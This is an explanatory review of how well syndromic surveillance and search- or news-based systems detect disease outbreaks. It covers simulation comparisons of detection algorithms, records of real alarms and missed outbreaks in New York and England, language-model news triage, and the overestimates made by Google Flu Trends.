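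Jackson, Baer and colleagues compared six algorithms on the same data in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (2007). They used records from nine emergency departments around Seattle and chose four syndromes that averaged 60, 35, 10 and 2 visits a day. The planted outbreaks had between 5 and 50 cases in total, lasted from 1 to 32 days and followed five shapes taken from historical epidemics, including an airborne release of a bioweapon. Each of the 310 resulting outbreaks was started on 183 different days of 2004. They set every algorithm to raise one alert per 100 days on the original counts, and called this an alert rate rather than a false alarm rate because some of the alerts may have been responses to real outbreaks.

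| Algorithm | All outbreaks | Pneumonia admissions (2 a day) | Respiratory visits (60 a day) | One-day outbreaks | 32-day outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 34% | 62% | 16% | 60% | 27% |
| C2 | 39% | 69% | 17% | 58% | 31% |
| C3 | 36% | 72% | 11% | 45% | 27% |
| EWMA, weight 0.4 | 41% | 81% | 13% | 53% | 37% |
| EWMA, weight 0.9 | 45% | 80% | 16% | 65% | 38% |
| Regression | 54% | 85% | 28% | 73% | 48% |

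Regression did best in nearly every comparison. Jackson and colleagues suggest that its weekday terms helped, because all four syndromes had strong weekly patterns that the other methods ignore. The averages depend on the mix of outbreaks, so the 54% would have been higher if more of the planted outbreaks had been large.

The differences between syndromes were larger than those between algorithms. Twenty extra cases on one day are more than 12 standard deviations of the daily count for pneumonia admissions but only 1.25 for respiratory visits. When 50 extra cases were spread over eight days in the bioweapon pattern, regression detected all the outbreaks among pneumonia admissions and 33% of those among respiratory visits. Common syndromes are still worth monitoring, because 50 extra pneumonia admissions imply far more illness in the city than 50 extra respiratory visits, and the admissions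 usually come later.

### Shape, speed and season

An outbreak is harder to detect if its cases arrive slowly. In the Seattle data, a single-day surge of 35 cases doubled the usual number of flu-like visits, and regression detected it 84% of the time. When the same 35 cases were spread over two days, regression detected them 55% to 74% of the time, depending on the outbreak's shape. C1 and C3 detected 27% of 32-day outbreaks, which is almost exactly what chance would give, because at a rate of one alert per 100 days, there is about a 28% chance of an alert in any 32-day period. Jackson and colleagues warn that this effect makes detection of long outbreaks look better than it is.

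An outbreak's shape mattered less than its duration. Regression detected between 53% and 57% of outbreaks in each of the five patterns, but it tended to raise the alarm sooner when most cases came early.

Stoto (2002), in *Statistical issues in syndromic surveillance systems*, tested speed more directly. Outside the flu season, his four algorithms nearly always caught the three-day outbreak described earlier. He also planted a slow outbreak that spread the same 18 cases over nine days. Outside the flu season, the three algorithms that combined several days of data had about a 20% chance of detecting the slow outbreak by the sixth day and 50% by the ninth. During the flu season, none of the four reached 10% by the ninth day. The hospital normally had about three such patients a day, so a slow outbreak could go unnoticed even if it added six days' worth of normal visits.

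Combining several days of data, as in the earlier fever example, helps detect slow outbreaks. When Mandl's group widened the detection window of its Boston system from one day to a week, sensitivity more than doubled at the same specificity. Adjusting to recent counts makes slow outbreaks harder to detect. Reis and Mandl point out that their model avoids daily alarms during a bad flu season, but it could also adjust to a slow attack and miss it. They proposed running a second model with a fixed seasonal pattern alongside it and telling users which model had raised the alarm.

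Jackson and colleagues concluded that the algorithms reliably detected only large surges over one or two days, or longer outbreaks that were very large relative to the background. An alert doctor or an epidemiologist looking at a graph would probably notice these anyway. Stoto similarly wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the window between barely detectable and obvious "may be small".

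### Comparing many algorithms on invented backgrounds

Some researchers simulate the background as well as the outbreaks, which lets them vary trend, season and randomness. Bédubourg and Le Strat tested 21 algorithms this way in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (2017). They generated 231,000 series of weekly counts from 42 combinations of simulation settings and tested the algorithms on the last 49 weeks of each series. They mostly used each algorithm's recommended settings instead of adjusting all of them to the same false alarm rate.

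| Algorithm | Weeks with a false alarm | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal regression, negative binomial | 0.7% | 45% | 36% |
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43% | 34% |
| Seasonal regression, Poisson | 3.3% | 68% | 57% |
| EARS C1 | 6.9% | 66% | 57% |
| EARS C3 | 7.4% | 54% | 8.5% |
| CUSUM with regression | 44% | 84% | 74% |
| OutbreakP | 60% | 70% | 68% |

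The improved Farrington method is a regression that compares the current week with the same time of year in the past and gives less weight to past outbreaks. The negative binomial version of the seasonal regression allows for more random variation than the Poisson version. CUSUM adds up each week's excess over the expected count until the total passes a limit.

The algorithms' false alarm rates differ too much to rank them by the detection column, but some algorithms are worse on both counts. C1 raised twice as many false alarms as the Poisson regression and detected slightly fewer outbreaks. OutbreakP's alarms were almost worthless, since 6.5% of them fell in outbreak weeks and about 6.2% would have done so if raised at random. The two seasonal regressions had an advantage because Bédubourg and Le Strat gave them the formula for trend and season that generated the data. Real counts follow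 no such formula, so the regressions would probably do worse in practice.

Noufaly and colleagues built daily series to resemble those of England's public health agency, which analysed more than 12,000 series each day. They compared EARS and the improved Farrington method with RAMMIE, the agency's own regression method. RAMMIE had the highest probability of detecting an outbreak and typically did so two to three days earlier than the Farrington method. But its average specificity was 95.3%, against 98.1% for the Farrington method. If these averages held for all 12,000 series, RAMMIE would raise about 560 false alarms a day and the Farrington method about 230. Part of the Farrington method's delay came from the test itself, because Noufaly and colleagues fed it seven-day totals, as its designers had built it for weekly data.

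### Which data stream catches which disease

An algorithm can find an outbreak only if the patients appear in its data. In *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* (2018), Colón-González, Lake and colleagues modelled how patients come to appear in four English data streams: a telephone helpline, family doctors in normal hours, family doctors out of hours, and emergency departments. They simulated epidemics, then estimated how many of the sick would use each service, how many of those services reported data, and how often staff would record the right syndrome.

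For pandemic flu, the researchers estimated that 10% of the sick would see a family doctor in normal hours, that the data covered 64% of the population, and that doctors would record 6% of the visits as flu-like illness. Multiplying these figures gives about one sick person in 260 who would appear in the data. For emergency departments, with 7% national coverage and fewer than 1% of the sick attending, about one in 26,000 would appear.

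All four streams detected every simulated flu pandemic, but at very different times. In the fastest-spreading one, the daytime family doctor data triggered an alarm on day 47, when about 14,000 people had symptoms. The emergency department data took until day 64, when 115,000 people had symptoms. If every emergency department had reported, detection would have taken 42 days. Season also mattered, as the family doctor data detected a fast pandemic starting in July about a week sooner than one starting in November.

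Results differed for cryptosporidiosis, a diarrhoeal disease that spreads through contaminated water. Monitoring emergency department data detected none of the planted outbreaks, because few people go to hospital with the disease. Monitoring family doctor data usually detected the largest outbreaks within three to eight days. For an even chance of detection in the best data stream, an outbreak had to cause symptoms in 700 to 1,300 people, depending on the area, and the alarm would come after about 18 days or more. In one rural area, where only 7% of the out-of-hours service reported, monitoring its data detected 5% of small outbreaks. Full coverage would have raised this to 93%, a far larger gain than any change of algorithm produced in the Seattle experiment.

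These alarms counted only if they lasted three days in a row, which kept false alarms close to zero. A department that acts on the first alarm would detect outbreaks earlier but investigate more false alarms.

Better sorting of patients also helps. *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics* (2018) planted a modelled flu epidemic centred on Baltimore in real health records. One of its two case definitions consistently led to earlier detection at any false alarm rate. Mandl's group compared three methods of grouping patients and found that using chief complaint alone gave the lowest sensitivity, while adding diagnostic codes gave the highest. The group's tests with two hospitals were also consistent with Stoto's point that pooling data hurts detection when all the cases go to one hospital.

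### Machine learning against the older rules

Recent tests of machine learning have not made the same kind of fair comparison. In *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series to evaluate early warning systems*, Hicketier, Bach and colleagues (2025) at Germany's Robert Koch Institute trained a rotation forest, which combines many decision trees, on German COVID-19 counts. Three algorithms looked back over the whole series and voted on which days belonged to an outbreak, and the forest learned to predict those labels from the previous 21 days. The researchers planted no outbreaks, and they compared the forest with C1.

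| Detector and level | Outbreak days flagged | Quiet days flagged | Outbreaks detected | Detected within five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation forest, whole country | 85% | 20% | 92% | 89% |
| C1, whole country | 17% | 1% | 85% | 56% |
| Rotation forest, counties | 58% | 20% | 73% | 63% |
| C1, counties | 16% | 2% | 69% | 64% |

Hicketier and colleagues conclude that the trained models outperform the older method, C1. But the forest flagged ten to twenty times as many quiet days as C1, which would also catch more outbreaks at a lower threshold. A detector that raised alarms at random on one day in five would catch 67% of outbreaks within five days, more than the forest caught at the county level. The forest also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of labels used to score it. It may be faster at the national level, but only a test at equal false alarm rates could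 show that.

In *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care*, Homburg, Danoe and colleagues (2025) developed ERNIE, which uses a language model to convert family doctors' notes into numbers, then picks out unusual notes and groups similar ones. They planted 30 invented consultations with symptoms of West Nile virus among real notes from February 2020. ERNIE flagged 29 of them and put 27 into a single cluster of 33 notes. Such a small outbreak would be almost invisible in the daily counts of a common syndrome. The test was fairly easy, though, because notes about mosquitoes are unusual in a Dutch winter.

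The evidence on ERNIE's false alarms is much more limited. Homburg and colleagues checked one quiet month, July 2022, and found no clusters. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a true rate of up to three false clusters a month. ERNIE produced 32 clusters in January and February 2020, but it is unknown how many reflected real illness. The published results do not compare ERNIE with an older algorithm on the same data, so they do not show how much the language model adds.

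The label "AI" can also be misleading. *Effectiveness of the Facility for Elderly Surveillance System (FESSy)* (2025) evaluates a Japanese care-home system whose "AI" alarm is the C1 rule.

### What planted outbreaks cannot show

Most of these experiments add patients directly to the right syndrome count. Mandl and colleagues note that in a real outbreak, staff may describe a respiratory infection in words that put it in another syndrome group, so fewer cases reach the count. Colón-González and colleagues allowed for this, but their inputs are uncertain. For example, their estimates of the share of flu patients who would go to an emergency department range from 0.5% to 5%.

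The simulated patients also behave as the researcher decides. News of an attack would send worried people to hospital, as it did around Washington in 2001, but none of these simulations includes that reaction. Researchers also have to guess how cases would rise and fall over time, although some of the patterns they use come from real epidemics. An outbreak that followed a different pattern could be easier or harder to detect.

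Setting the threshold is easier in an experiment than in practice. Jackson and colleagues chose each threshold using the same background counts they planted the outbreaks in, so the alert rate came out as intended. A health department has to set its threshold from past years, and it may get many more alerts than it planned for if hospitals join the system or visits increase. Results from one city are also a poor guide to another, because daily counts differ in size and regularity.

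These experiments end when the alarm sounds, so they don't test whether an epidemiologist would take it seriously. Jackson and colleagues chose one alert per 100 days because they thought the more common rates, one every 20 to 30 days, would make users less likely to follow up. Planting cases in health data cannot test that assumption about how users behave.

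## What syndromic surveillance found and missed in practice

When a surveillance system raises an alarm, health department staff have to find out whether the patients who triggered it have anything in common. Few departments have published what they found. Sosin and DeThomasis, in *Evaluation Challenges for Syndromic Surveillance*, reviewed the 99 abstracts submitted to the field's national conference in 2003. Of the 35 that evaluated a system, 37% mentioned its alarms, 20% mentioned an investigation, and none estimated whether early detection had improved anyone's health. The best evidence therefore comes from a few places that counted and investigated their alarms.

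### Behind the alarms

New York City began collecting patients' chief complaints electronically from emergency departments in November 2001. Software sorted each day's visits into four main syndromes (respiratory, fever, diarrhoea and vomiting) and looked for citywide rises and for clusters around a hospital or home postcode. The city set the threshold to give about one false alarm per syndrome every 100 days, a rate its investigators could keep up with (Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004, *Syndromic Surveillance in Public Health Practice, New York City*). *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, by Balter, Weiss and colleagues, reviewed all the diarrhoea and vomiting alarms up to August 2004.

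Three papers report comparable counts for other places. *Should We Be Worried?* (Terry, Ostrowsky and Huang) covers the first nine months of surveillance in Westchester County, just north of the city. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) covers England. *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system* covers clinics, primary schools and pharmacies in rural China.

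| Place and period | Alarms | Follow-up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2001–2004, diarrhoea and vomiting | 98 citywide, 138 local | 20 investigations recorded in writing | Seasonal epidemics and one other citywide rise; no local outbreak |
| Westchester County, 2003, eight syndromes | 59 | 34 | No event that doctors and laboratories would have missed |
| England, 2013–2015, many syndromes | 67,505 | Nearly all scored by an analyst | 62 judged worth an alert, 380 worth watching |
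| Rural China, 15 months | 40 | At least 27 | 5 confirmed outbreaks |

In New York, 73 of the 98 citywide alarms came during yearly outbreaks of norovirus and rotavirus, two common causes of stomach illness. Investigators also believed that diarrhoea had really increased after the August 2003 power cut. None of the 138 local alarms led to the discovery of an outbreak, so by the rule of three, the positive predictive value of a local alarm was probably below about 2%.

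This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the 138 clusters may have been small outbreaks that investigators could not confirm. Most of the patients had gone home by the time the software flagged a cluster. Emergency doctors seldom order stool tests, and hospitals resisted requests for more because the results rarely change treatment.

Fever and respiratory alarms did no better. In the first year, Heffernan and colleagues counted 25 such alarms around hospitals, when chance should have produced about seven. Chance alone didn't explain them, but no local alarm lasted more than a day in the same area, and none led to the detection of an outbreak. In *Field Investigations of Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance Signals*, Steiner-Sichel, Greenko and colleagues report more than 40 investigations of local alarms in 2002 and 2003, none of which confirmed an outbreak. The three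 New York papers cover overlapping periods, so their totals can't be added together.

The Chinese system had the best predictive value, with one alarm in eight corresponding to an actual outbreak. It detected four of its five outbreaks through reports from a single primary school, and three of the five were chickenpox or mumps, which are much easier to recognise than a fever.

### Sorting 67,505 alarms by machine

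England's analysts score each alarm on its size, whether it repeats an earlier one, whether other data sources show the same rise and whether it runs against the national trend. They usually refer high-scoring alarms to a consultant epidemiologist. About one alarm in 1,100 led to an alert to public health colleagues. That proportion is not a true predictive value because, as Lake and colleagues caution, the analysts' decisions may have been wrong.

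Lake and colleagues trained several classifiers to predict those decisions. They recommend naive Bayes, which treats each characteristic of an alarm as separate evidence and combines the probabilities. It labelled 104 alarms as alerts, including 32 of the 62 that the epidemiologists had classed as alerts. Another classifier labelled 13 alarms as alerts and was right about 11, but missed the epidemiologists' other 51 alerts.

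If naive Bayes had been used only to choose which alarms people should review, it would have cut the number from 67,505 to 864, including 54 of the 62 alerts and 311 of the 380 alarms worth watching. This reduction overstates the labour saved, because analysts do much of the work before the classifier runs. Its inputs include the analysts' scores and whether the analyst had called in a consultant, which was among the most informative inputs. Lake and colleagues propose the classifier as an aid to decisions and to training new staff.

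### Why known outbreaks raised no alarm

Balter and colleagues also checked the 49 gastrointestinal outbreaks that the city had learned about in other ways during the same period, and found that the emergency-department data had flagged none of them. By the rule of three, the system's sensitivity to such outbreaks was probably below about 6%.

| Why there was no alarm | Outbreaks |
|---|---|
| Few or no patients went to an emergency department | 36 |
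| Many patients were visitors who had left the city before falling ill | 2 |
| Patients went to a hospital that sent no data | 3 |
| Patients arrived over several days or weeks | 3 |
| Staff logged the patients as a group, for example as "school incident" | 2 |
| A combination of the last three problems | 2 |
| No specific reason published | 1 |

Better statistics would not have detected the first 38 outbreaks, because the patients never entered the data. The other 11 were potentially detectable, and Balter and colleagues reconstructed one. About 150 children at a primary school fell ill with what was probably norovirus, and 65 went to the same emergency department, where a doctor reported the outbreak that day. The hospital was not part of the surveillance system. When the researchers added its records and reran the daily analysis, the software found six diarrhoea cases in the school's postcode,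 compared with an expected 0.2.

That is a very strong statistical result, but it ranked only 25th among the city's 138 local clusters, and Balter and colleagues doubt that anyone would have investigated it. Heffernan and colleagues, apparently discussing the same outbreak, had written that the system would have detected it if the hospital had taken part. Both statements can be true, because the system could have raised an alarm that staff had no reason to pick out from the rest, and they would still have missed the outbreak.

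The analysis had also split the children into a vomiting group and a diarrhoea group, and mixed them with patients of all ages. Analysing only ages 5 to 17 gave stronger alarms on two successive days. Doing this routinely, with four age groups and three ways of combining the symptoms, would have added 296 alarms a year to the 86 or so the city already had.

Surveillance software can miss even a large group of patients at a participating hospital because of how staff routinely record complaints. In December 2002 a nursing home reported 80 sick residents, and ambulances took some of them to a hospital in the system. Staff there had entered the ambulance service's call types, such as "sick" or "multiple casualty incident", instead of the patients' complaints, so the software could not recognise vomiting or diarrhoea.

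### Data faults, holidays and news

Text matching can also count cases that aren't real. Westchester's software searched complaints for "temp" and "hot" to find fevers, so it also picked up "attempted suicide" and "gunshot". Some hospitals noted which symptoms patients did not have, so "denies fever" was counted as a fever. Terry and colleagues found at least one misleading term in every list of patients they reviewed. For the rarer syndromes, three complaints could set off an alarm, so one or two such errors mattered. Staff removed the terms as they found them, and errors became less common.

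On holidays, some patients go to emergency departments because their family doctors are closed, and hospitals send their files less reliably. In New York, a median of 97% of departments reported on time on weekdays, compared with 86% on weekends and holidays. The city's first influenza alarm of the 2001–02 season came on Christmas Day. The alarms continued for six more days, and laboratory results later confirmed that influenza had arrived, though an analyst could reasonably have attributed the first alarm to closed doctors' offices.

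News coverage brings in patients who would otherwise have stayed at home, as it did around Washington during the anthrax attacks. In March 2003, days after the World Health Organization's alert about the illness later named SARS, New York had four days of citywide respiratory alarms. A hospital serving a mostly Asian neighbourhood also had a cluster of fevers. Doctors called 16 of the patients and reached five, all of whom were getting better. One of the five had come in because of the news reports. Morbey, Smith and colleagues (2021) warn in *Evaluating multi-purpose syndromic surveillance systems* that publicity and government advice can change who seeks care, which makes counts harder to interpret when officials most want them.

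### Pharmacies and helplines

Pharmacy sales and helpline calls should in principle rise before visits to a doctor do. *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries* (Mutawalli, Dyda and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies of data sources that do not require a visit to a doctor. The best results were for seasonal epidemics. In France, pharmacy sales rose about two and a quarter weeks before family doctors' reports did and flagged every seasonal epidemic without a false alert.

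Results for individual outbreaks were much poorer. In Sweden, calls to a health helpline gave a clear signal only for outbreaks of more than 1,000 people. Pharmacy sales there showed the two largest diarrhoea outbreaks, but they also jumped when there was no known outbreak. A Canadian study found no clear relation between sales of stomach remedies and outbreaks, many of which happened in long-term care homes whose purchases were not in the data. In San Francisco, drug sales had a sensitivity of 4% to 14% and a specificity of 97% to 100%, according to *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks*.

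At least seven of the ten studies in the 2026 review do not report whether a health department responded. A two-week lead over doctors' reports is therefore potential warning time, and nobody has shown how much of it a department could use.

### Who noticed first

In the best-documented emergencies, people usually recognised the problem before an automated count did.

| Event | Who noticed first | What the counts contributed |
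|---|---|---|
| Contaminated water, Milwaukee, 1993 | People who reported absences and unusual medicine sales to the health department | Later analysis found a rise in sales weeks earlier |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Hospital doctors and laboratories | Too few cases to register |
| Two *Salmonella* outbreaks, north-east England, 2013 | For at least one, the local health protection team | Alarms that analysts judged low risk |
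| Influenza pandemic, 2009 | In the US, laboratories testing two children in California | Tracking |
| Vaping-related lung injury, 2019 | Doctors treating young adults | Case finding and size estimates |
| COVID-19, 2019–20 | Doctors in Wuhan | Tracking |
| Measles, West Texas, 2025 | Doctors and laboratories, starting with two unvaccinated children | None needed, since one confirmed case is reason to act |

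The field's founding example is Milwaukee, where a parasite in the water supply made more than 400,000 people ill. Stoto's article in Issues in Science and Technology notes that sales of diarrhoea medicine had more than tripled weeks before officials knew of the outbreak. Mutawalli and colleagues cite an estimate that earlier detection could have prevented up to 85% of the cases. That estimate assumes a health department would have picked out this rise from many harmless ones and known how to respond. New York has had no such waterborne outbreak since it built its system, so this benefit of earlier detection remains untested there.

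The 2001 anthrax cases show how little time syndromic surveillance can gain. *Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax* (2001) covers the first ten inhalational cases, and an eleventh case followed. *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics* (Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues, 2003) traced how each of the 11 patients was diagnosed. Seven were admitted to hospital at their first visit. The other four first went home with diagnoses such as bronchitis, gastroenteritis or a viral illness, and only two of them had been to an emergency department. A system based on emergency department visits would therefore have had two early patients to count.

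Routine cultures identified the bacterium in eight of the 11 patients, usually within a day. The other three had already taken antibiotics, which can stop the bacteria from growing, and needed special tests. An alarm on the day of admission would not have sped up the diagnosis, because investigators would still have had to collect and culture samples. Buehler and colleagues expect surveillance to be faster than diagnosis for diseases that begin with a long period of vague symptoms and that routine tests do not reveal. A large attack with such a disease might raise the counts before any doctor made the diagnosis, but no real event has tested this.

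In England, alarms coincided with an outbreak but did not help detect it. A university ball and a street food festival in neighbouring cities caused two *Salmonella* outbreaks in February and March 2013. Alarms for vomiting and diarrhoea went off in the region, but analysts were seeing similar ones every day and judged them low risk. Visits to family doctors peaked two days after the local team had learned of the festival outbreak from other sources.

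Famous emergencies are a biased sample for judging syndromic surveillance, because doctors notice rare or severe illness, while ordinary norovirus seasons get little historical attention. Syndromic surveillance sometimes detected seasonal waves before other sources did. In the autumn of 2002, New York's gastrointestinal alarms preceded widespread reports of outbreaks in institutions such as nursing homes.

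Detection algorithms did better in a comparison that Stoto describes. Experts picked out 15 natural outbreaks in data from five metropolitan areas, and four research teams tried to find them without knowing the dates. With a false alarm every two to six weeks, each team's best algorithms found all eight respiratory outbreaks and typically six of the seven gastrointestinal ones. These results are compatible with New York's score of zero out of 49 because the experts had chosen outbreaks that were visible in the data, while New York's list came from doctors, schools and nursing homes and included many outbreaks that left no trace in emergency departments.

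### Following an epidemic already under way

Tracking an outbreak is easier than detecting one, because officials who know what is spreading can watch one syndrome closely, accept more false alarms and check the count against laboratory results. New York's Christmas influenza alarm came two weeks before positive laboratory tests increased and three weeks before a network of reporting doctors saw more influenza-like illness. In the Netherlands, van den Wijngaard, van Asten and colleagues concluded in *Validation of Syndromic Surveillance for Respiratory Pathogen Activity* (2008) that respiratory syndromes reflect the activity of the underlying pathogens.

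How well a syndrome count tracks a disease depends on which pathogen causes most of the cases. Connecticut uses emergency visits as its main source of data on stomach illness in the community because doctors there do not have to report norovirus. *Evaluation Of The Connecticut Hospital Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance System* (2022) found that these visits moved in the opposite direction to bacterial infections, even after adjusting for season. The same was true of visits for bloody diarrhoea, which should pick out severe illness. A health department that relied on total visits could see them fall while food poisoning rose.

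*The use of syndromic surveillance for decision-making during the H1N1 pandemic* describes 26 syndromic systems running in the Ontario health departments it covered during the 2009 pandemic. Ten of them supplied data only weekly. Only about a third had a protocol for responding to the results, so even for tracking, many departments had arranged to collect data before deciding how to use them.

*A Cross-sectional Survey to Assess Awareness of Syndromic Surveillance by Clinicians* reports that officials used syndromic surveillance data during the COVID-19 pandemic to judge the effect of distancing rules. Trends from that period should be interpreted with care because, as Morbey and colleagues point out, lockdowns and new diagnostic codes change the data series themselves.

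Counts can also help estimate the size of an outbreak. In 2012, German officials used spreadsheets and emails to count about 11,000 cases of gastroenteritis linked to frozen strawberries, according to *Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections*. They set up that system in response to the outbreak, so it could not have given the first warning. Such figures are a minimum because many people with a stomach illness never seek care.

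### Does silence reassure?

After Buehler and colleagues published their doubts about detection in 2003, Dembek, Cochrane and Pavlin, who ran such systems, objected in a letter that readers might conclude that hospital-based surveillance was ineffective and unproven. Defenders of these systems also point to benefits other than early warning, such as closer working relationships with hospitals and the ability to search records for individual cases. Westchester built a closer relationship with its hospitals using about three staff hours a week. *Innovative Uses for Syndromic Surveillance* (O'Connell, Zhang and colleagues, 2010) describes queries for specific diseases that doctors in Miami are required to report but sometimes do not.

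The most common defence of syndromic surveillance is that normal counts are reassuring. New York officials took comfort from them during the anthrax attacks of 2001 and the Republican convention of 2004. As with air samplers, the value of this reassurance depends on the system's sensitivity. A week without alarms is good evidence against a citywide epidemic, which would probably trigger them, but almost no evidence against a local outbreak, since New York's system flagged none of the 49 known ones.

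In autumn 2001, normal counts correctly indicated that there had been no mass exposure in New York, though a hospital worker there died of inhalational anthrax that October. Steiner-Sichel and colleagues rightly note that during the SARS scare, the return to normal counts reassured the health department more than its immediate investigation could. But that reassurance takes days, and it applies only to large or fast-growing outbreaks.

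### The US programme in 2025 and 2026

The National Syndromic Surveillance Program receives data from most US emergency departments, so the gap that hid New York's school outbreak is now much less common. The programme's documented uses still lean towards tracking and case finding. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, an association of health department staff, has published accounts of monitoring three respiratory viruses at once in Pennsylvania, finding pesticide poisonings in Oregon, and automated alerts in Illinois about patients who had travelled from regions affected by Ebola. Like the Miami searches, the Illinois alerts look for particular people and do not depend on an unusual total.

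Data access is a weaker point. Health departments control who else may see the data they contribute, so when an outbreak crosses a state line, analysts on each side can see only a small rise. One of the Council's listed goals is a data access agreement that half of the participating jurisdictions would adopt. Even if the programme reaches that goal, many neighbouring departments will still have to arrange access case by case.

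Staffing is harder to document. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 2,400 jobs at CDC but gave no figure for this programme. State and local epidemiologists do most of the daily review, and coverage figures do not show how many of them have time for it. New York's experience suggests that reviewers' time matters as much as the number of hospitals covered, since data from the missing hospital would have produced an alarm that probably nobody would have followed up.

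## Trials and records of systems that read searches, news and reports

New York's investigators had more clusters of patients than they could follow up. Analysts in event-based surveillance have the same problem on a larger scale because they work with text from all over the world, most of which describes nothing new. But text can reveal an outbreak in a place that shares no hospital data. Internet searches seemed even more promising because people often look up their symptoms before they see a doctor.

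### From an article to an analyst

Suppose a provincial newspaper reports that twelve workers at a poultry market have severe pneumonia. Software collects the article along with thousands of other items from news sites, social media and official bulletins. A filter discards items unrelated to health. Simple filters look for keywords, so they let through an article about election fever and lose one that uses a local name for an illness. The software then removes duplicates, since hundreds of outlets may run the same agency story. A classifier identifies the disease, place and number of cases in the article, and a ranking program scores how urgent it looks. Finally, an analyst reads the items near the top, looks for confirmation and decides whether to tell anyone.

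Duplicates do more than waste time. If ten sites copy one rumour, a program that counts reports will treat it as ten confirmations.

Language models can now do much of the work in every step before the last. EPIWATCH, a system from the University of New South Wales, uses custom models built on OpenAI's technology to process reports in many languages, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance*. BEACON, which Boston University and the news-tracking project HealthMap launched in April 2025, is probably the system that relies most on language models. *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* (haokaitseng, 2026), by a staff member at Taiwan's disease control agency, describes how BEACON works. Separate AI agents extract the key facts from a report, judge how credible the source is, assess severity and urgency, and draft a structured notice. Editors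 review and expand each draft before publication.

A better model's value depends on how many irrelevant items it lets through. Suppose 10,000 items arrive in a day and 10 of them are relevant. A filter that keeps 90% of the relevant items and wrongly keeps 5% of the rest would pass on 9 relevant items and about 500 irrelevant ones. At two minutes per item, an analyst would need 17 hours to read them. If the filter wrongly kept only 0.5% of the rest, the analyst would have about 59 items to read, which would take two hours. Keeping 100% of the relevant items instead of 90% would add only one item a day, although that item might be the most important.

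Developers publish the number of sources or languages a system covers more readily than the amount of work it creates for analysts. A blog post by haokaitseng compares fourteen systems by access and technology, but gives no figures for how many items reach analysts or how many of those turn out to matter.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's searches. It tried to predict the share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. CDC publishes this share from a network of reporting doctors, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google could produce its estimate in about a day.

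Engineers took weekly counts of the 50 million most common American search queries from 2003 to 2007, tested how closely each had followed CDC's figures, and combined the 45 best into a single measure. They then used the share of searches that matched those queries to estimate the share of doctor visits.

Google's engineers chose the search queries for Google Flu Trends from 50 million candidates but had only 1,152 data points to match them against. If one unrelated query in 100,000 had tracked flu by chance, there would have been 500 such queries, more than ten times as many as the model used. Other queries rise every winter for reasons unrelated to flu. The engineers removed queries about high school basketball by hand because its season coincides with flu season, but they could have missed less obvious coincidences.

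Google Flu Trends had its first serious test in the influenza pandemic of 2009, and it missed the first wave, which reached the United States in spring. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the model's estimates with doctor visits nationwide and emergency visits in New York City.

| Peak of the epidemic | Share of visits that were flu-like | Google's estimate |
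|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, United States | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Spring 2009, New York City | 14.3% | 1.4% (for the whole state) |
| Autumn 2009, United States, updated model | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Winter 2012–13, United States, updated model | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Winter 2012–13, New York City, updated model | 5.9% | 12.7% |

Staff from Google and CDC investigated the miss in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). They found that 48% of the search volume in the original model came from queries about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia. People made fewer of these searches in 2009 than the past relationship with flu would have predicted. The pandemic also began in spring, when sick people may use different search terms. Searches for "swine flu" soared, but the model could not use them because they had no history of following seasonal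 flu.

In September 2009, Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries, with most of the search volume coming from flu symptoms. Cook and colleagues report that the new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with CDC's figures during the first wave, against 0.29 for the old model's. But Google had trained the new model on data from that wave, so the 0.95 does not show that the model would have detected it. Cook and colleagues also left out two weeks of intense news coverage. By the measure Olson and colleagues use, the spring wave both began and peaked nationally in the first of those weeks, when an early warning would have been useful.

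The updated model then made the opposite error, with estimates that were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013 and well above CDC's at the peak of the 2012–13 season. Olson and colleagues also calculated when each source would have shown that an epidemic had begun. On Google's figures, the 2012–13 epidemic started eight weeks early nationally, equivalent to a two-month false alarm in an alarm system, and eleven weeks early in New York City. Its national peak came three weeks late.

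Google mostly relied on correlation, which hid the problem. In the 2012–13 season, the estimates explained 94% of the week-to-week variation in New York's emergency visits even though their peak was more than twice as high. Correlation measures whether the estimates rise and fall at the right times, but an alarm threshold depends on their level.

### What went wrong and what later models corrected

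Frequent news about flu in the winter of 2012–13 probably led healthy people to search for it, but this cannot fully explain the overestimates. They began more than a year earlier, and the same model had remained accurate despite news coverage in the autumn of 2009. Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 the company reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Someone with a cold could then have made several flu searches that they would not otherwise have made. Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so outsiders could not check this directly.

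Another cause, according to Olson and colleagues, was that the later epidemics differed in season, geography and patients' ages from those Google used to train its model. The original model explained 91% of the variation in national flu visits during the years used to build it and 64% afterwards. For New York, the figure fell from 89% to 3%.

The errors in Google's flu estimates were also predictable. If an estimate was too high one week, the next was usually too high as well, so Google could have corrected them by regularly comparing them with CDC's figures. Even three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate of current flu than Google's latest estimates. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

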